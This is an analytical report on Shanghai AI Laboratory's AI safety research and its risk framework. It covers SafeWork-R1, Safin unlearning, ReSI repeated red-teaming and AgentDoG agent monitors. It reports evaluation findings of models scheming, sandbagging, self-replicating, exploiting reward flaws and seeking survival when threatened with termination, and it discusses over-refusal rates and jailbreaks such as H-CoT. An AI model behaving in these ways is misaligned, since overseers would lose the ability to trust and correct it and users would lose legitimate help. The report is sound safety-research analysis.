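Much of Shanghai AI Laboratory's safety research starts from the idea that a model's safety should improve as fast as its capability. Yang, Lu and colleagues (2024) set out this idea in *Towards AI-45° Law*, a position paper from the laboratory's safety centre. Zhou Bowen, the laboratory's director, is the last author. The laboratory has since trained several models with this aim.

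### The diagonal and the danger zones

The AI-45° principle is more a diagram than a formula, with capability on the horizontal axis, safety on the vertical axis, and a 45-degree line marking where both have advanced equally. Yang and colleagues want development to stay near this line, with some flexibility "within a defined range", but they don't specify the range. They think AI is currently well below the line and call the result "crippled AI", meaning systems that are powerful but fragile. They blame a tendency to fix problems only after they appear. Red-teaming, for example, finds particular weaknesses but can't cover every threat.

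The area below the diagonal contains a red line for irreversible catastrophes and a yellow line that gives early warning of them. Yang and colleagues cite the five limits from the Beijing dialogue for the red line and the Venice statement for the yellow line. These citations are better evidence of the dialogues' influence than similar wording would be, though they show influence on a laboratory, not on a ministry or a company.

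### Layers of methods and levels of trust

Yang and colleagues sort safety methods into three layers, modelled on computer scientist Judea Pearl's "ladder" of causal reasoning. The lowest, approximate alignment, fits a model to examples of good behaviour. One such method is supervised fine-tuning, which trains a model further on sample questions with suitable answers. In the intervenable layer, people or other models inspect and correct the system, for instance by rating its answers during training. In the reflectable layer, the system evaluates what would happen if it acted differently. It might use a world model to predict the harm from an action before taking it.

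The paper also describes five levels of trustworthiness, with higher levels relying more on reflection. The models named in the table are the paper's own examples, while the robot and the agents are illustrations.

| Level | What people can rely on | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Perception | Accurate intake of information | The Llama, Qwen and InternLM language models |
| Reasoning | Steps that people can follow and check | OpenAI's o1-preview, which reviews safety policy as it reasons |
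| Decision-making | Timely physical actions that fit human values | A household robot that stops near a child and can explain why |
| Autonomy | Self-restraint while working alone | A research agent that stays within its permissions when its plan changes |
| Collaboration | Open and stable dealings with people and other systems | Purchasing agents from rival firms that keep to agreed rules |

Logogram questions how the framework sorts some methods. The framework places machine unlearning, which removes particular knowledge from a model, in the lowest layer and training on human ratings in the middle one, even though both often work by fine-tuning a model away from unwanted behaviour. It also lists mechanistic interpretability and scalable oversight as methods, although they are closer to research goals. Logogram concludes that the framework points to useful areas of research but is not a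 detailed plan for making AGI safe. Yang and colleagues partly concede this by leaving empirical validation to future work.

### Whether the diagonal can guide a developer

The axes have no units, which is a serious problem because the angle of the line depends on their scales. A 45-degree line is meaningful only if one unit of safety equals one unit of capability. Percentages don't solve this, because the same gain in percentage points can represent very different improvements. Raising the share of dangerous requests a model refuses from 50 to 59 per cent cuts its failures by about a fifth, while raising it from 90 to 99 per cent cuts them by nine tenths.

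Capability is also hard to reduce to one number. At a forum the laboratory organised in July 2026, Zhou said that AI's success rate on programming tasks had risen from about 5 to 88 per cent in a year. But the best model completed only 3 per cent of scientific discovery tasks from start to finish, almost unchanged in 18 months. Long and Wang (龙 and 王, 2026) report these figures in *中外学者共议AI能力边界与安全底线*.

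Safety scores vary even more. *Safin-1.5* (2026), a report by the laboratory's Safin team, includes results for the team's previous model, against which 0.25 per cent of attacks succeeded in one test and 82 per cent in another. An average of the two would be nearly useless for assessing frontier risk, because the worst result usually matters most.

The line should probably also curve upwards. Yang and colleagues expect catastrophic dangers to grow as AI approaches human-level intelligence. If they are right, each further gain in capability requires more additional safety in a very capable model than in a weak one.

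It is also unclear what a developer below the line should do. The definition concerns rates of improvement, so a developer that starts with a gap and then improves safety and capability equally will keep the gap. Closing it requires either improving safety faster or holding capability back, which are very different decisions for a company with a release date. According to *R²AI* (2025), a later paper that builds on the principle, temporary dips below the line are tolerable, persistent ones raise the risk of catastrophic misalignment, and rising above the line may stall innovation unnecessarily. But a company would still need to know how long a dip can last before it counts as persistent.

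Although it is called a law, the AI-45° principle is an exhortation. It doesn't predict how AI will develop, unlike the scaling laws that relate a model's performance to its size, and its authors think that actual development departs from it. It may still be useful inside the laboratory by helping safety researchers argue for staff and computing power. It depends on one claim that researchers can test, which is that a model can become safer without becoming less capable.

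More recently, in July 2026, Zhou compared AI development to climbing a mountain. He told reporters that people used to see development and safety as a tug of war, but in climbing, every step up needs a safe foothold. A climber shouldn't ignore danger to reach the top, or stop moving for the sake of safety. Fan and Jiang describe this as the first time he had proposed the comparison. It improves on the diagonal in one way: a climber tests a foothold before putting weight on it, so safety comes slightly before capability. But climbers also turn back in bad weather, and Zhou didn't say in the interview when a developer should do the same.

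He seems to take the danger seriously. He distinguished AI's risks as a tool, such as cyberattacks, from its risks as a thinking subject, which he compared to a tiger cub that is adorable when small but may turn on people once grown. His position also fits official policy well. In the same interview he praised the leadership's long-standing commitment to coordinating development and security, and officials can easily accept a principle that treats too much caution as a mistake.

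### SafeWork-R1

Zhou wants researchers to "make safe AI" instead of "making AI safe", by which he means building safety in during development. *SafeWork-R1* (2025) describes the laboratory's best-known attempt to do this. The researchers started from Qwen2.5-VL-72B, an Alibaba model that handles text and images, and trained three checker models, none larger than Qwen, to score its answers.

The safety checker was trained mainly on about 45,000 examples of images with text. Its six categories include "unnecessary refusal", so a model cannot get full marks by refusing everything. The value checker was trained on 80,000 examples to judge whether an answer respects human values. The knowledge checker gives lower scores to correct answers that the model was unsure of, because rewarding lucky guesses would teach bad reasoning.

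Training had four stages:

1. The model imitated long worked examples of reasoning, many of which came from more capable models.
2. It practised general tasks by reinforcement learning, and then general, safety and value tasks together. The researchers chose this order because models tend to forget safety when they later train on complex problems.
3. It learned to reason more briefly. A model's reasoning about a harmful request often contains dangerous material even when the final answer is safe.
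4. It learned to search for outside information and to state how confident it was.

In the second stage, the reward was a weighted sum:

Total reward = w₁R(visual focus) + w₂R(helpfulness) + w₃R(format) + w₄R(task)

The task term covers safety, values and factual accuracy. The researchers kept the weights at similar scales so that no term would dominate. In any such sum, however, a very helpful answer can make up for some lack of safety.

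In the third stage, the researchers sorted the model's answers to each general question by length and moved a little credit from the longer half to the shorter half. The total stayed the same, so the model learned to answer more briefly without getting a higher reward overall.

| Benchmark score (%) | Qwen2.5-VL-72B (base) | SafeWork-R1 | GPT-4.1 | Claude Opus 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safety, average of four tests | 63.4 | 89.2 | 84.1 | 75.3 |
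| General reasoning, average of five tests | 61.2 | 68.9 | 64.6 | 72.6 |
| Instruction following (IF-Eval) | 86.3 | 74.9 | not given | not given |

The first two rows support the claim that safety and capability can rise together, but the third, an 11.4-point fall in instruction following, does not. The researchers regard this fall as insignificant, though a company that sells a model to businesses would probably disagree.

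The reasoning gain is also hard to interpret, because the long worked examples in the first stage could have produced much of it without any safety training. A better baseline would be the same model given the same general training without the safety tasks. The existing comparison shows that one training programme can improve both safety and reasoning, but it doesn't rule out that the safety tasks made the reasoning gain smaller.

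Under attacks spread over several turns of conversation, 90.2 per cent of SafeWork-R1's responses were harmless, compared with 60.6 per cent for the base model and 81.0 per cent for Claude 3.7 Sonnet. However, the laboratory scored the responses with its own safety checker, which had also supplied rewards during training, and a model can learn to satisfy the checker that trains it. When the researchers read some of the conversations, they found harmful content that the checker had not scored as very harmful.

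Most of these tests concern ordinary safety. In one example, a user asks for snowboarding tips and attaches a picture of a trick in a city street, and the model adds a warning about the surroundings. This is sensible but has little to do with loss of control. The researchers also report that SafeWork-R1 never used deceptive strategies in conversations with volunteers, 237 of whom gave usable results. The conversations covered subjects such as fairness and self-harm, and the model had no particular reason to deceive anyone.

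The method doesn't depend on one base model. The laboratory repeated the training on three others, including a 70-billion-parameter model from DeepSeek. That model's share of harmful responses in one test fell from 62.0 to 0.2 per cent. Its score on a hard mathematics competition rose from 67.1 to 74.2, while two other capability scores fell by about a point. Logogram objects that SafeWork-R1's training does not obviously differ from the standard training of leading models, whereas "safe by design" usually means a new architecture.

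### Safin-1 and removable knowledge

The Safin models come closer to a new architecture. *Safin-1* (2026) describes models that the laboratory built by adding a memory to Alibaba's Qwen3.5. As the model reads, it saves snapshots of its internal state and can return to them later. The researchers added a permanent entry to this memory, called the "Safety State", which the model can use as much as each word requires. They trained the entry on only 1,000 harmful requests with safe answers and 915 harmless requests with helpful ones, and left the rest of the model unchanged.

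This experiment has a better baseline than SafeWork-R1's. The researchers trained a second copy on the same data with LoRA, a common fine-tuning method that takes little compute. In the larger, 35-billion-parameter model, the Safety State cut the average success rate of attacks from 5.9 to 2.8 per cent, slightly better than LoRA's 3.0. Refusals of harmless requests rose from 17.6 to 19.6 per cent, compared with 27.6 for LoRA. But the average on four capability tests fell from 82.1 to 78.6, so the model moved up and to the left on the laboratory's diagram, becoming safer but less capable.

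People can also detach the Safety State without changing the rest of the model. This makes its effect easy to measure, but anyone with the weights could presumably remove it.

Safin-1.5, from October 2026, deals more directly with frontier risk. Safin-1 correctly answered 82.6 per cent of multiple-choice questions about hazardous biology and 58.3 per cent of those about cyberattacks, compared with the 25 per cent expected from guessing. Ordinary unlearning adjusts the parameters that hold such knowledge, but those parameters also hold useful knowledge, and later training can restore the dangerous knowledge.

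The Safin team tried to move hazardous knowledge into parts of the model that it could delete. Safin-1 is a mixture of experts, in which each layer has many small sub-networks, called experts, and a router that sends each piece of text to a few of them. The team added 16 removable experts to the 256 in each layer. In training, hazardous text changed only the removable experts and the router, while general text changed only the original experts and the router. The team then deleted the removable experts and applied light unlearning to the rest of the model.

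| Version of Safin-1 | Hazardous biology (%) | Cyberattacks (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 82.6 | 58.3 |
| Ordinary unlearning, before and after further training | 56.9, then 81.7 | 32.7, then 47.2 |
| Experts deleted, put back for further training, deleted again | 36.2, then 40.8 | 29.5, then 32.5 |
| Experts deleted, further training without them | 36.2, then 64.0 | 29.5, then 41.8 |

This is a large improvement on ordinary unlearning, and the score on a test of general knowledge fell by only about two points. But the best results depend on the developer keeping the deleted experts and putting them back before each update. Someone who downloads an open model doesn't have those experts, so their situation is closer to the last row, where further training on ordinary data restored more than half of the lost biology score. The method therefore suits companies that keep their weights private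 better than it suits China's many open-weight developers. The developer also keeps a full version with the hazardous knowledge for "authorized users", so safety depends partly on who those users are.

### Repeated attack and repair

The laboratory's other main line of alignment research in 2026 is based on the view that developers must keep repairing a model's safety, because models now change often and an update that improves one skill can weaken an older safeguard. Zheng, Zhang and colleagues (2026) describe an automated method for making these repairs in *ReSI*, short for recursive safety improvement.

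Each round begins with programs that attack the current model and save every attack that succeeds. The system then trains cheap trial versions, each with a different mix of attacks and alignment methods, and gives the most promising ones full training. A new version M can replace the old one only if it passes a gate with three conditions:

- attacks succeed less often against M than against the current model;
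- M's compliance with harmless requests ≥ the original model's compliance − ε;
- M's instruction following ≥ the original model's instruction following − ε.

Here ε is a small permitted loss. Each comparison is with the original model, so small losses can't build up over many rounds. If no version passes, the process stops. The gate is stricter than SafeWork-R1's weighted sum because a gain in one condition can't make up for a failure in another.

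Zheng and colleagues tried the method on four models. The most informative test is X-Teaming, an attack that adapts over several turns and was not used in training. The method reduced its average success rate from 86.0 to 31.5 per cent. Among the leading commercial and open models they tested, the lowest rate was 56.7 per cent, for OpenAI's GPT-5.6-Luna.

Safin-1.5 combines this procedure with the removable experts. X-Teaming succeeded against it 32.1 per cent of the time, compared with 64.8 per cent for Safin-1 and 84.9 per cent for Claude Opus 5. The success rate of H-CoT, an attack that plants false reasoning in the model's chain of thought, fell from 82 to 14 per cent. The team counts H-CoT as an unfamiliar attack but also used H-CoT samples when choosing between versions, so the X-Teaming result is stronger evidence.

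The main drawback is over-caution. Safin-1.5 fully complied with only 86.8 per cent of harmless requests, compared with 98.8 to 100 per cent for the four outside models. Most of the drop seems to come from the attack-and-repair stage, since the version with removable experts had scored 95.2 per cent before it. A model that refuses more will often look safer in tests of attacks, so some of Safin-1.5's lead over the commercial models is probably due to its over-caution.

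The gate also implements only half of the AI-45° principle. It limits how much a safety update can reduce capability, but it doesn't stop a capability update when safety has fallen behind. A developer below the diagonal would most need a gate on capability updates, which is also the gate that could delay a product.

### Guardrails for agents and use outside the laboratory

The laboratory also works on external safeguards for models. *AgentDoG* (2026) presents a separate model that monitors everything an AI agent does during a task and tries to identify why an action was unsafe, whereas most guardrails only label actions safe or unsafe. In *AgentDoG 1.5* (2026), a proxy copies the agent's activity to the guardrail while the agent works, and the guardrail intervenes just before the agent delivers its final reply. This timing keeps delays short, but it may be too late to prevent harm earlier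 in the task, such as the agent deleting the wrong files.

Some Chinese researchers criticise external safeguards of this kind. Gao Xinbo, the president of Xidian University, told the July forum that patches and bolted-on guardrails had stopped working, because a model that can reason and plan can find their blind spots and deceive strategically. Jiang Yugang of Fudan University was more moderate, saying that people need both moral education and police. The laboratory's programme is closer to Jiang's position, since it continues to develop guardrails alongside its safety training.

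It is unclear whether any independent group has reproduced these results or any company has adopted the methods. The results come from the laboratory or, for ReSI, from a team that also includes researchers at Tsinghua, two other Chinese universities and the National University of Singapore. Outsiders can test at least some of the work because the laboratory has openly released the models and data for the first AgentDoG. For SafeWork-R1, repeating the attack tests with a judge that had no part in the training would be a useful check.

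The documented transfer of technology is from companies to the laboratory. SafeWork-R1 and Safin-1 both started as Alibaba models, which the laboratory could study and retrain because Alibaba had published the weights. Evidence that companies defer to the laboratory would have to show them adopting its methods, for example a technical report in which Alibaba's Qwen team credits one of these methods for a change to its own training.

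## Shanghai AI Laboratory's risk framework and its tests of models

Shanghai AI Laboratory and Concordia AI wrote the Frontier AI Risk ManagementFramework to help companies decide whether a finished model is safe enough to release. Version 1.0 came out in July 2025 and version 2.0 in July 2026. The laboratory has run two rounds of tests based on the framework, on 18 models in 2025 and on 13 newer ones by early 2026.

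In November 2026, Concordia AI and Z.AI (also known as Zhipu AI) published a companion for open-weight models, *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (Tse, Galeev and colleagues, 2026). It goes through version 2.0 stage by stage and identifies the measures that stop working once anyone can download a model. This problem is important in China, where many developers publish their weights.

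### From a list of dangers to a decision

The first step in using the framework is to list what could go wrong. AI45Lab's *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework*, the laboratory's web page for the project, lists four groups of risk, each with a different source. Misuse comes from outsiders who want to do harm. Loss of control comes from a model's tendency to undermine control, though it also includes a passive form in which people gradually stop supervising. Accidents come from human error or a model's misjudgement, for instance in a power grid, where one failure can set off others. Systemic risks come from a poor fit between widespread AI and existing institutions, so they can arise even if no single model is dangerous.

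Sorting risks by source helps people choose a remedy. Checking users' identities may stop a criminal, but it does nothing about a model that deceives its makers. Some events fit two groups, though. The OpenAI agent's attack on Hugging Face in July 2026 could reasonably count as an accident or as loss of control.

The next step is to set two lines for each danger, a red line for an outcome that nobody should accept and a yellow line for an early warning. Shanghai AI Lab's *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (2025) defines yellow lines for the laboratory's first tests as concrete threat scenarios that could contribute to a red-line outcome. Version 2.0 has specific red lines for cyberattacks, biological and chemical dangers, large-scale manipulation, and loss of control. Several red lines in the 2024 Beijing statement prohibit abilities rather than outcomes.

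The user then analyses the model along three dimensions (E-T-C). Deployment environment (E) covers where and how people use the model, including the law, the kinds of users and the available oversight. Threat source (T) is whatever could set off the harm, such as an attacker, a careless operator or the model itself. Enabling capability (C) is what the model can do without added safeguards. The most important are "bottleneck" capabilities, which most directly determine whether a harm can happen. If attackers already have most of what they need, whether the model can supply the one thing they lack matters more than its average score.

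The same model can therefore carry very different risks depending on how it is released. A model that is good at spotting mistakes in laboratory procedures is fairly safe when a company offers it only to staff at known hospitals. On an anonymous public website, the deployment environment and the threat sources are both worse, although the model's capabilities haven't changed. If the weights are open, the capabilities can change too, because outsiders can retrain the model. Tse and colleagues think a developer should judge an open-weight model by the most that a well-resourced group could get out of it.

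Developers should carry out this analysis before training and before release, and keep monitoring afterwards. They should repeat the affected tests after any material change in the training data, the architecture, the tools an agent can use or the release method. The analysis places the model in one of three zones.

| Zone | General decision | Decision for open weights |
|---|---|---|
| Green | Routine deployment with continuous monitoring | Full release, if modified copies would also be acceptably safe |
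| Yellow | Stronger safeguards and controlled deployment | Staged or restricted release, or hosted access while the developer decides about the weights |
| Red | Suspend development, deployment or both | Postpone release; if the weights are already out, rely on responses by others, such as hosting platforms |

In the red zone, it matters whether a company suspends development or only deployment. A company that only delays the launch can keep improving the model and using it internally. Delaying the launch would be enough if the danger came from customers, but not if the model itself was likely to escape or deceive its developers.

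Choosing safeguards is hardest in the yellow zone. Version 2.0 relies on checking who the users are, filtering the model's inputs and outputs, and overseeing where people deploy it, all of which require the developer to run the service. For open models, Tse and colleagues put more weight on removing hazardous material from the training data, because nobody can reactivate knowledge that a model never acquired. They count this among the most durable defences, but a filtered model can still use dangerous information that someone supplies later. Separate guard models protect less because anyone with the weights can switch them off, although they still prevent some accidents. The developer repeats the analysis and adds safeguards until the remaining risk is acceptable.

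Finally, version 2.0 provides for risk committees, review boards and clear lines of accountability inside a company. These bodies can't control people who later retrain or host an open model, so the companion also calls for governance at hosting platforms and among companies that adapt or deploy models. Tse and colleagues acknowledge that it is unsettled who should be responsible when someone modifies an open model to do harm.

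### Measurement and judgement

To apply the framework, testers can measure how many practice servers a model breaks into, how often it refuses a dangerous chemistry question, and whether a copy of it runs on another machine. It is much harder to decide which score should count as a warning. A yellow line could be set at a success rate of 30 per cent or 60 per cent, and the choice depends on how test scores translate into harm outside the test.

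Red lines depend even more on judgement because a laboratory has to assess them without waiting for the outcome to happen. When researchers conclude that no model has crossed a red line, they are estimating what the models would enable in the world. Deployment environments and threat sources also have no natural units.

For open models, Tse and colleagues add a fourth dimension, societal resilience, meaning how well a society can withstand and recover from harm that AI causes. A model crosses a threshold when E, T and C together exceed what society can absorb. They recommend judging all four together rather than testing each separately. This is sensible, but two careful users could easily put the same model in different zones. Resilience also differs between countries, which is a problem for open weights. A model might be acceptable in a country where suppliers screen orders for synthetic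 DNA and unacceptable in one where they don't, yet people in both countries can download it.

Another partial solution is to compare a model with what is already available. If an open model can only do what cheap tools already do, releasing it adds little risk. But if every release is slightly more dangerous than the last, each one can look acceptable while the total risk grows. Tse and colleagues therefore want developers to review the overall trend periodically and adjust the threshold for release.

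Western developers have not solved this problem either. Anthropic has said it is "uncertain how to choose a specific threshold" (Future of Life Institute, 2025). It instead kept a list of worrying capabilities related to chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, which it shared only with selected organisations. Outsiders could not check this list as they could a published framework, but there are good security reasons not to publish exactly what would make a model useful to a weapon builder.

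### The tests of July 2025

For the first round, the laboratory chose 18 models that were available by 10 July 2025. Eight came from Alibaba and DeepSeek, and the other ten from Meta, Mistral, Anthropic, Google and OpenAI. Thirteen had open weights. The researchers included large and small models, and ordinary and reasoning models, to see whether size or reasoning ability was associated with particular risks.

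They first measured the models' general abilities, from coding and mathematics to agent tasks. They then tested for seven risks.

| Risk area | Kind of test | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Cyber offence | Security challenges on practice servers; autonomous attacks in a test environment | No model crossed the yellow line |
| Biological and chemical risks | Finding errors in laboratory procedures; hazardous knowledge and willingness to refuse | The researchers could not rule out that most models were in the yellow zone |
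| Persuasion and manipulation | Shifting the opinions of people or other models through conversation | Most models in the yellow zone |
| Strategic deception and scheming | Dishonesty under pressure; deliberately performing badly in tests | Most models green, certain reasoning models yellow |
| Uncontrolled AI research and development | Appearing to share the developers' aims while pursuing another | No model crossed the yellow line |
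| Self-replication | Setting up a complete working copy on another machine without supervision | Most models green, certain reasoning models yellow |
| Collusion | Several agents cooperating in fraud | No zone given |

No model reached a red zone. The researchers assigned no zone to collusion because the danger comes from several agents interacting, and they did not think they could assess it from the properties of one model. The seven areas cover misuse, loss of control and systemic risk, but not accidents or the passive form of loss of control, in which people gradually hand over decisions.

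The persuasion result shows how difficult the zones are to apply. Under the framework, a yellow model needs stronger safeguards and controlled deployment. Most of the 18 models were yellow for persuasion and only five of the 18 had closed weights, so several of the yellow models must have been open ones whose deployment nobody could control any longer. The industry may have missed a serious warning, or the yellow line may be too low to be much use in deciding which models need restrictions, and both could be partly true. A model that can change opinions in a conversation is useful to a propagandist, but good speechwriters already offer similar help.

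The test for uncontrolled AI research checks whether a model secretly pursues a different objective from the one its developers gave it. It does not measure whether the model can carry out AI research without people, so a model could be an excellent AI researcher and still pass. The green result therefore provides little reassurance about recursive self-improvement.

The biological and chemical result is the most tentative of the seven, and the researchers thought firmer claims would require detailed threat modelling. They were also concerned that safety scores for cyber offence, persuasion and collusion had gradually declined in newer models. In cyber offence, the decline is probably due to newer models being more skilled at many kinds of technical work, as one would expect under the AI-45° principle when safety fails to keep up with capability.

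### One model from test to zone

OpenAI's o4-mini is a good example for the cyber tests because it was among the strongest models in the first round. The danger is misuse, and the threat source is an attacker outside OpenAI. The environment is relatively favourable because the weights are closed and OpenAI can restrict or remove accounts.

The table compares o4-mini's general abilities with those of two open models.

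| Score (%) | o4-mini | DeepSeek-R1-0528 | Qwen-2.5-7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Programming problems (LiveCodeBench) | 91.8 | 83.8 | 38.2 |
| General assistant tasks (GAIA) | 61.2 | 50.3 | 6.7 |
| Competitive programming (USACO) | 62.9 | 47.9 | 3.3 |

These scores help identify which models to watch, though they do not determine the zone. In later tests, the laboratory found a strong correlation between general reasoning and success in security challenges. Because o4-mini had the highest score of all 18 models on each of these three benchmarks, it was one of the likelier models to cross the yellow line for cyber offence.

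The researchers then gave the models the two cyber tests. In the security challenges, a model scores points by gaining access to a practice server and finding a hidden marker. In the autonomous test, it has to turn an analysis of a weakness into a working attack by itself. No model crossed the yellow line, so o4-mini was green for cyber offence. Under the framework, OpenAI could continue to offer it with routine safeguards and monitoring. If o4-mini had been yellow, OpenAI would still have decided for itself whether to restrict it.

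DeepSeek-R1 was also rated green for cyber offence, but that rating deserves less confidence because anyone can download and retrain the model, and DeepSeek can't monitor the copies. Under the 2026 companion, an open model should cross the same threshold at a lower measured capability than a closed one.

Suppose, for example, that the yellow line in a cyber test is 50 points for a closed model and 40 for an open one. An open model that scores 38 is green. But if an outside team could raise its score to 45 with further training, the developer should have treated it as yellow from the start. A test of the model as released would not reveal this.

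### The update of February 2026

Version 1.5 of the technical report *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (Liu, Yu and colleagues, 2026) covers 13 models available by the end of January 2026. The eight Chinese models came from six developers (Alibaba, ByteDance, MiniMax, Moonshot, Tencent and Zhipu AI), compared with two developers in the first round. DeepSeek had two models in the first round but none in the second. The five foreign models included OpenAI's GPT-5.2 and Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5.

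Liu and colleagues give several reasons for updating the tests after only seven months. Agents had become common, and the length of the tasks they could complete half the time was doubling about every seven months, according to METR, an American organisation that tests AI models. By late 2025, open models also accounted for about a third of usage on OpenRouter, a service that gives developers access to many models.

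| Risk area | What the researchers added | Main finding | Mitigation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cyber offence | 17 more complex scenarios, for 32 test environments in all | In security challenges, models solved easy and medium tasks but failed those that needed long planning | Attacking and defending agents worked against each other, and this improved the repair of flaws |
| Persuasion | Ten newly released models, tested on how well they persuade other models | Reasoning models were much more persuasive than earlier generations | A training method cut opinion shifts by up to 62.36% |
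| Strategic deception | Training data with a small share of flawed examples | A share of 1–5% was enough for dishonesty to spread to other subjects | Fewer flawed examples gave a small improvement in honesty |
| Uncontrolled AI research | Agents that expand their own memory and tools | Agents exploited flaws in their rewards and reused unsafe tools | Safety reminders gave only superficial protection |
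| Self-replication | Agents with limited resources, under threat of termination | Some dangerous failures, including behaviour aimed at survival | None among the headline results |

The persuasion mitigation looks like the most successful, and the researchers report that it did not reduce the models' general capabilities. But 62.36 per cent is the largest reduction they found, so the typical reduction was presumably smaller. They also describe the method as a way to reduce "persuasion vulnerabilities", which suggests that it makes a model harder to persuade. If so, it would protect AI agents from manipulation by other agents but do less to protect people from a persuasive model.

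The findings on deception are more worrying for developers, because they train on enormous quantities of text and user feedback and may find it difficult to keep flawed examples well below 1 per cent. Cleaner data helped only a little, but Liu and colleagues still present it as a necessary first step, though not as a solution.

The researchers also studied agents running on OpenClaw, an agent program, as they interacted on Moltbook, a social network for AI agents, where an agent might learn unsafe behavior from other agents' posts. They cautiously reported no clear decline in safety. A model that stays safe on one social network could still become less safe after months of work with a company's own tools and files.

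The update has no new biological or chemical tests. This is its most important omission, because the first report could not rule out that most models had crossed the yellow line in that area, and it called for deeper assessment. The update's overview table marks which tests are new, whereas the first report's table gave a zone for every test except the one for collusion. This change makes it harder for a company to see what it should do about a result.

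### Weaknesses in the design

In both rounds, the laboratory tested models that were already available, so the results could influence safeguards on existing services or the next generation of models, but not the original decision to release. Earlier access would require an agreement with the developer. A developer can also commission a test, as DeepSeek did for Concordia AI's *DeepSeek V4 Pro 0813 Systemic Risk Assessment* (2026). The laboratory does not mention any special access in its list of tested models, even for the closed Chinese ones, Alibaba's Qwen3-Max and ByteDance's Doubao-Seed-1.8.

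The developer of a closed model may also filter requests or answers, so a low score in outside testing can mean either that the model lacks a dangerous ability or only that the filters hid it. The framework defines enabling capability as what a model can do without added safeguards, which an outsider can't fully observe in a closed model. With open weights, the laboratory could get much closer by retraining a model to stop refusing and then testing it. Tse and colleagues consider this worst-case testing necessary before an open release. They point out that ordinary questions and answers establish only a lower bound on what a model could do.

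Weak elicitation, meaning that testers fail to bring out a model's full ability, could also have lowered the cyber scores. Liu and colleagues found that agents tended to succeed on the first attempt or not at all, and seldom recovered from an error. They treat this as a limit of current agents, but it may partly be a limit of the software built around the models, since good agent software can help a model notice and correct its mistakes. A well-funded attacker would put more effort into that software than a research team testing 13 models would.

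The green results for cyber offence from July 2025 are a poor guide to the models of late 2026. By April 2026, the scientists at the London dialogue rated frontier systems' hacking ability far higher. In August, Concordia AI reported that the indices in its risk monitor had risen severalfold and that several models had crossed a key threshold.

Another problem, which Tse and colleagues note, is that frontier models increasingly distinguish tests from real use and exploit loopholes in evaluations. This matters much more for deception tests than for knowledge tests. A model that answers a knowledge question correctly has clearly shown what it knows, but a model that behaves honestly only during tests would be placed in the green zone. The laboratory tests for sandbagging, but this can catch only models that do it clumsily. A yellow result for deception is therefore much stronger evidence than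 a green one.

The laboratory also has an interest in the outcome. It co-wrote the framework, designed many of the tests, interpreted the results and developed the mitigations that it reports as successful. Researchers in that position may be slow to notice that a threshold is badly set. The laboratory also develops advanced models, but neither list of tested models includes one of its own. It would have had full access to them before release, and testing them would have been an easy way to show that it applies the framework to itself.

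The laboratory did not clear the models of biological risk, placed most of them in the yellow zone for persuasion and reported that safety reminders hardly worked. If it had mainly wanted to reassure Chinese industry, it could have published a much more favorable report.

Its claims about influence need more caution. Zhou Bowen's university publication page, which credits the first report to Chen, Lu and colleagues (2025), describes it as "adopted by international AI safety institutions" without naming any. Readers could also mistake the figures in the web version of the update, AI45Lab's *Safety Report*, for test results. The report has a table of precise scores and concludes that "the model" meets the safety thresholds, but a note describes the benchmark data as illustrative.

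### Similar risks, different maturity

There is good evidence that Chinese and Western evaluators now study much the same dangers. The laboratory's seven risk areas are similar to those that evaluators test in London and San Francisco, and some of the tools are the same. One of the two testing platforms in Shanghai AI Lab's first report was Inspect, which Britain's AI Security Institute built and released openly. The security challenges in the 2026 update come from CyBench, a benchmark that many Western testers use. AI Frontiers likewise describes the laboratory's evaluations as building on global best practices.

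According to the International AI Safety Report's *Second Key Update* (2025), three leading developers added safeguards to new models because their own pre-release tests could not rule out that the models might help someone create biological weapons. The Shanghai researchers reached almost the same conclusion in their July 2025 report, but about a different set of models, which other companies had already released.

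Interest in frontier risk extends beyond one laboratory. *ForesightSafety Bench* (Tong, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) presents another framework for testing frontier risks, from the Beijing Institute of AI Safety and Governance and the Chinese Academy of Sciences' Institute of Automation. Sheehan and Singer (2025), in *How China Views AI Risks and What to do About Them*, see growing concern about loss of control and the abuse of open models in a Chinese standards roadmap. Chinese and Western researchers also write together. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026) has contributors from Concordia AI, Oxford, MIT and Stanford. Tse and colleagues thank Li Chaozhuo, presumably the BAAI researcher who appeared with Whitfield Diffie in June 2026, for comments on the open-weight companion, which gives the work at least a small link to the Beijing academy.

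The case that Chinese work is less mature rests mostly on what happens after a model is tested. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* lists twelve developers that have published frontier safety policies, including companies from South Korea and the United Arab Emirates but none from mainland China. In such a policy, a company states what it will do when a model becomes dangerous. The Shanghai framework is advice from a laboratory that doesn't control the companies, so even a good threshold in it doesn't oblige anyone to act.

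The Western policies have weaknesses too. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) assumes that all twelve will inevitably have shortcomings, because standards for managing AI risk are so new. A company can also rewrite its policy when a deadline approaches. But a published policy gives outsiders something to hold the company to, and it applies to models the company can still delay.

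The Chinese work seems close to Western practice in the risks it covers but considerably behind in connecting test results to decisions. The difference in test quality is harder to judge. The laboratory tests a wide range of models and publishes its results, whereas some Western developers keep their most sensitive findings private. Its weakest points are late access to models and limited effort to bring out their worst-case abilities. Both are also common among outside evaluators in the West who have no agreement with a developer.

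Earlier access would address several of these weaknesses. If Alibaba or ByteDance gave the laboratory a model a month before launch, without the usual filters, its researchers could measure the model's abilities directly, test safeguards and assign it a risk zone while the company could still act on the result. The 2026 companion cites one Chinese release that came close to this, in which Z.AI let security partners examine GLM-5.3 before publishing the weights. But Z.AI chose the partners and co-wrote the companion.

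## Official roles the institutes hold

Shanghai AI Laboratory can advise companies on thresholds, but its advice would carry more weight if a public authority had requested it. Since 2025 the institutes have gained two roles that come close to such a request. BAAI and the Shanghai laboratory belong to CnAISDA, China's counterpart to foreign AI safety institutes, and the laboratory's director chairs a national working group on AI safety standards. Neither role comes with a published instruction to study or test for frontier risk, so the institutes only partly meet the mandate test.

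### What CnAISDA is

CnAISDA made its debut in Paris on 11 February 2025, at an AI summit side event organised by a Tsinghua University governance institute and the Shanghai Qi Zhi Institute. DigiChina's *What do we know about China’s new AI safety institute?* (2025) lists eight members, including the state-backed laboratories BAAI, the Shanghai laboratory and Qi Zhi. The others are Tsinghua and Peking universities, the Chinese Academy of Sciences' Institute of Automation, and two think tanks under the industry ministry, CAICT and the China Center for Information Industry Development (CCID).

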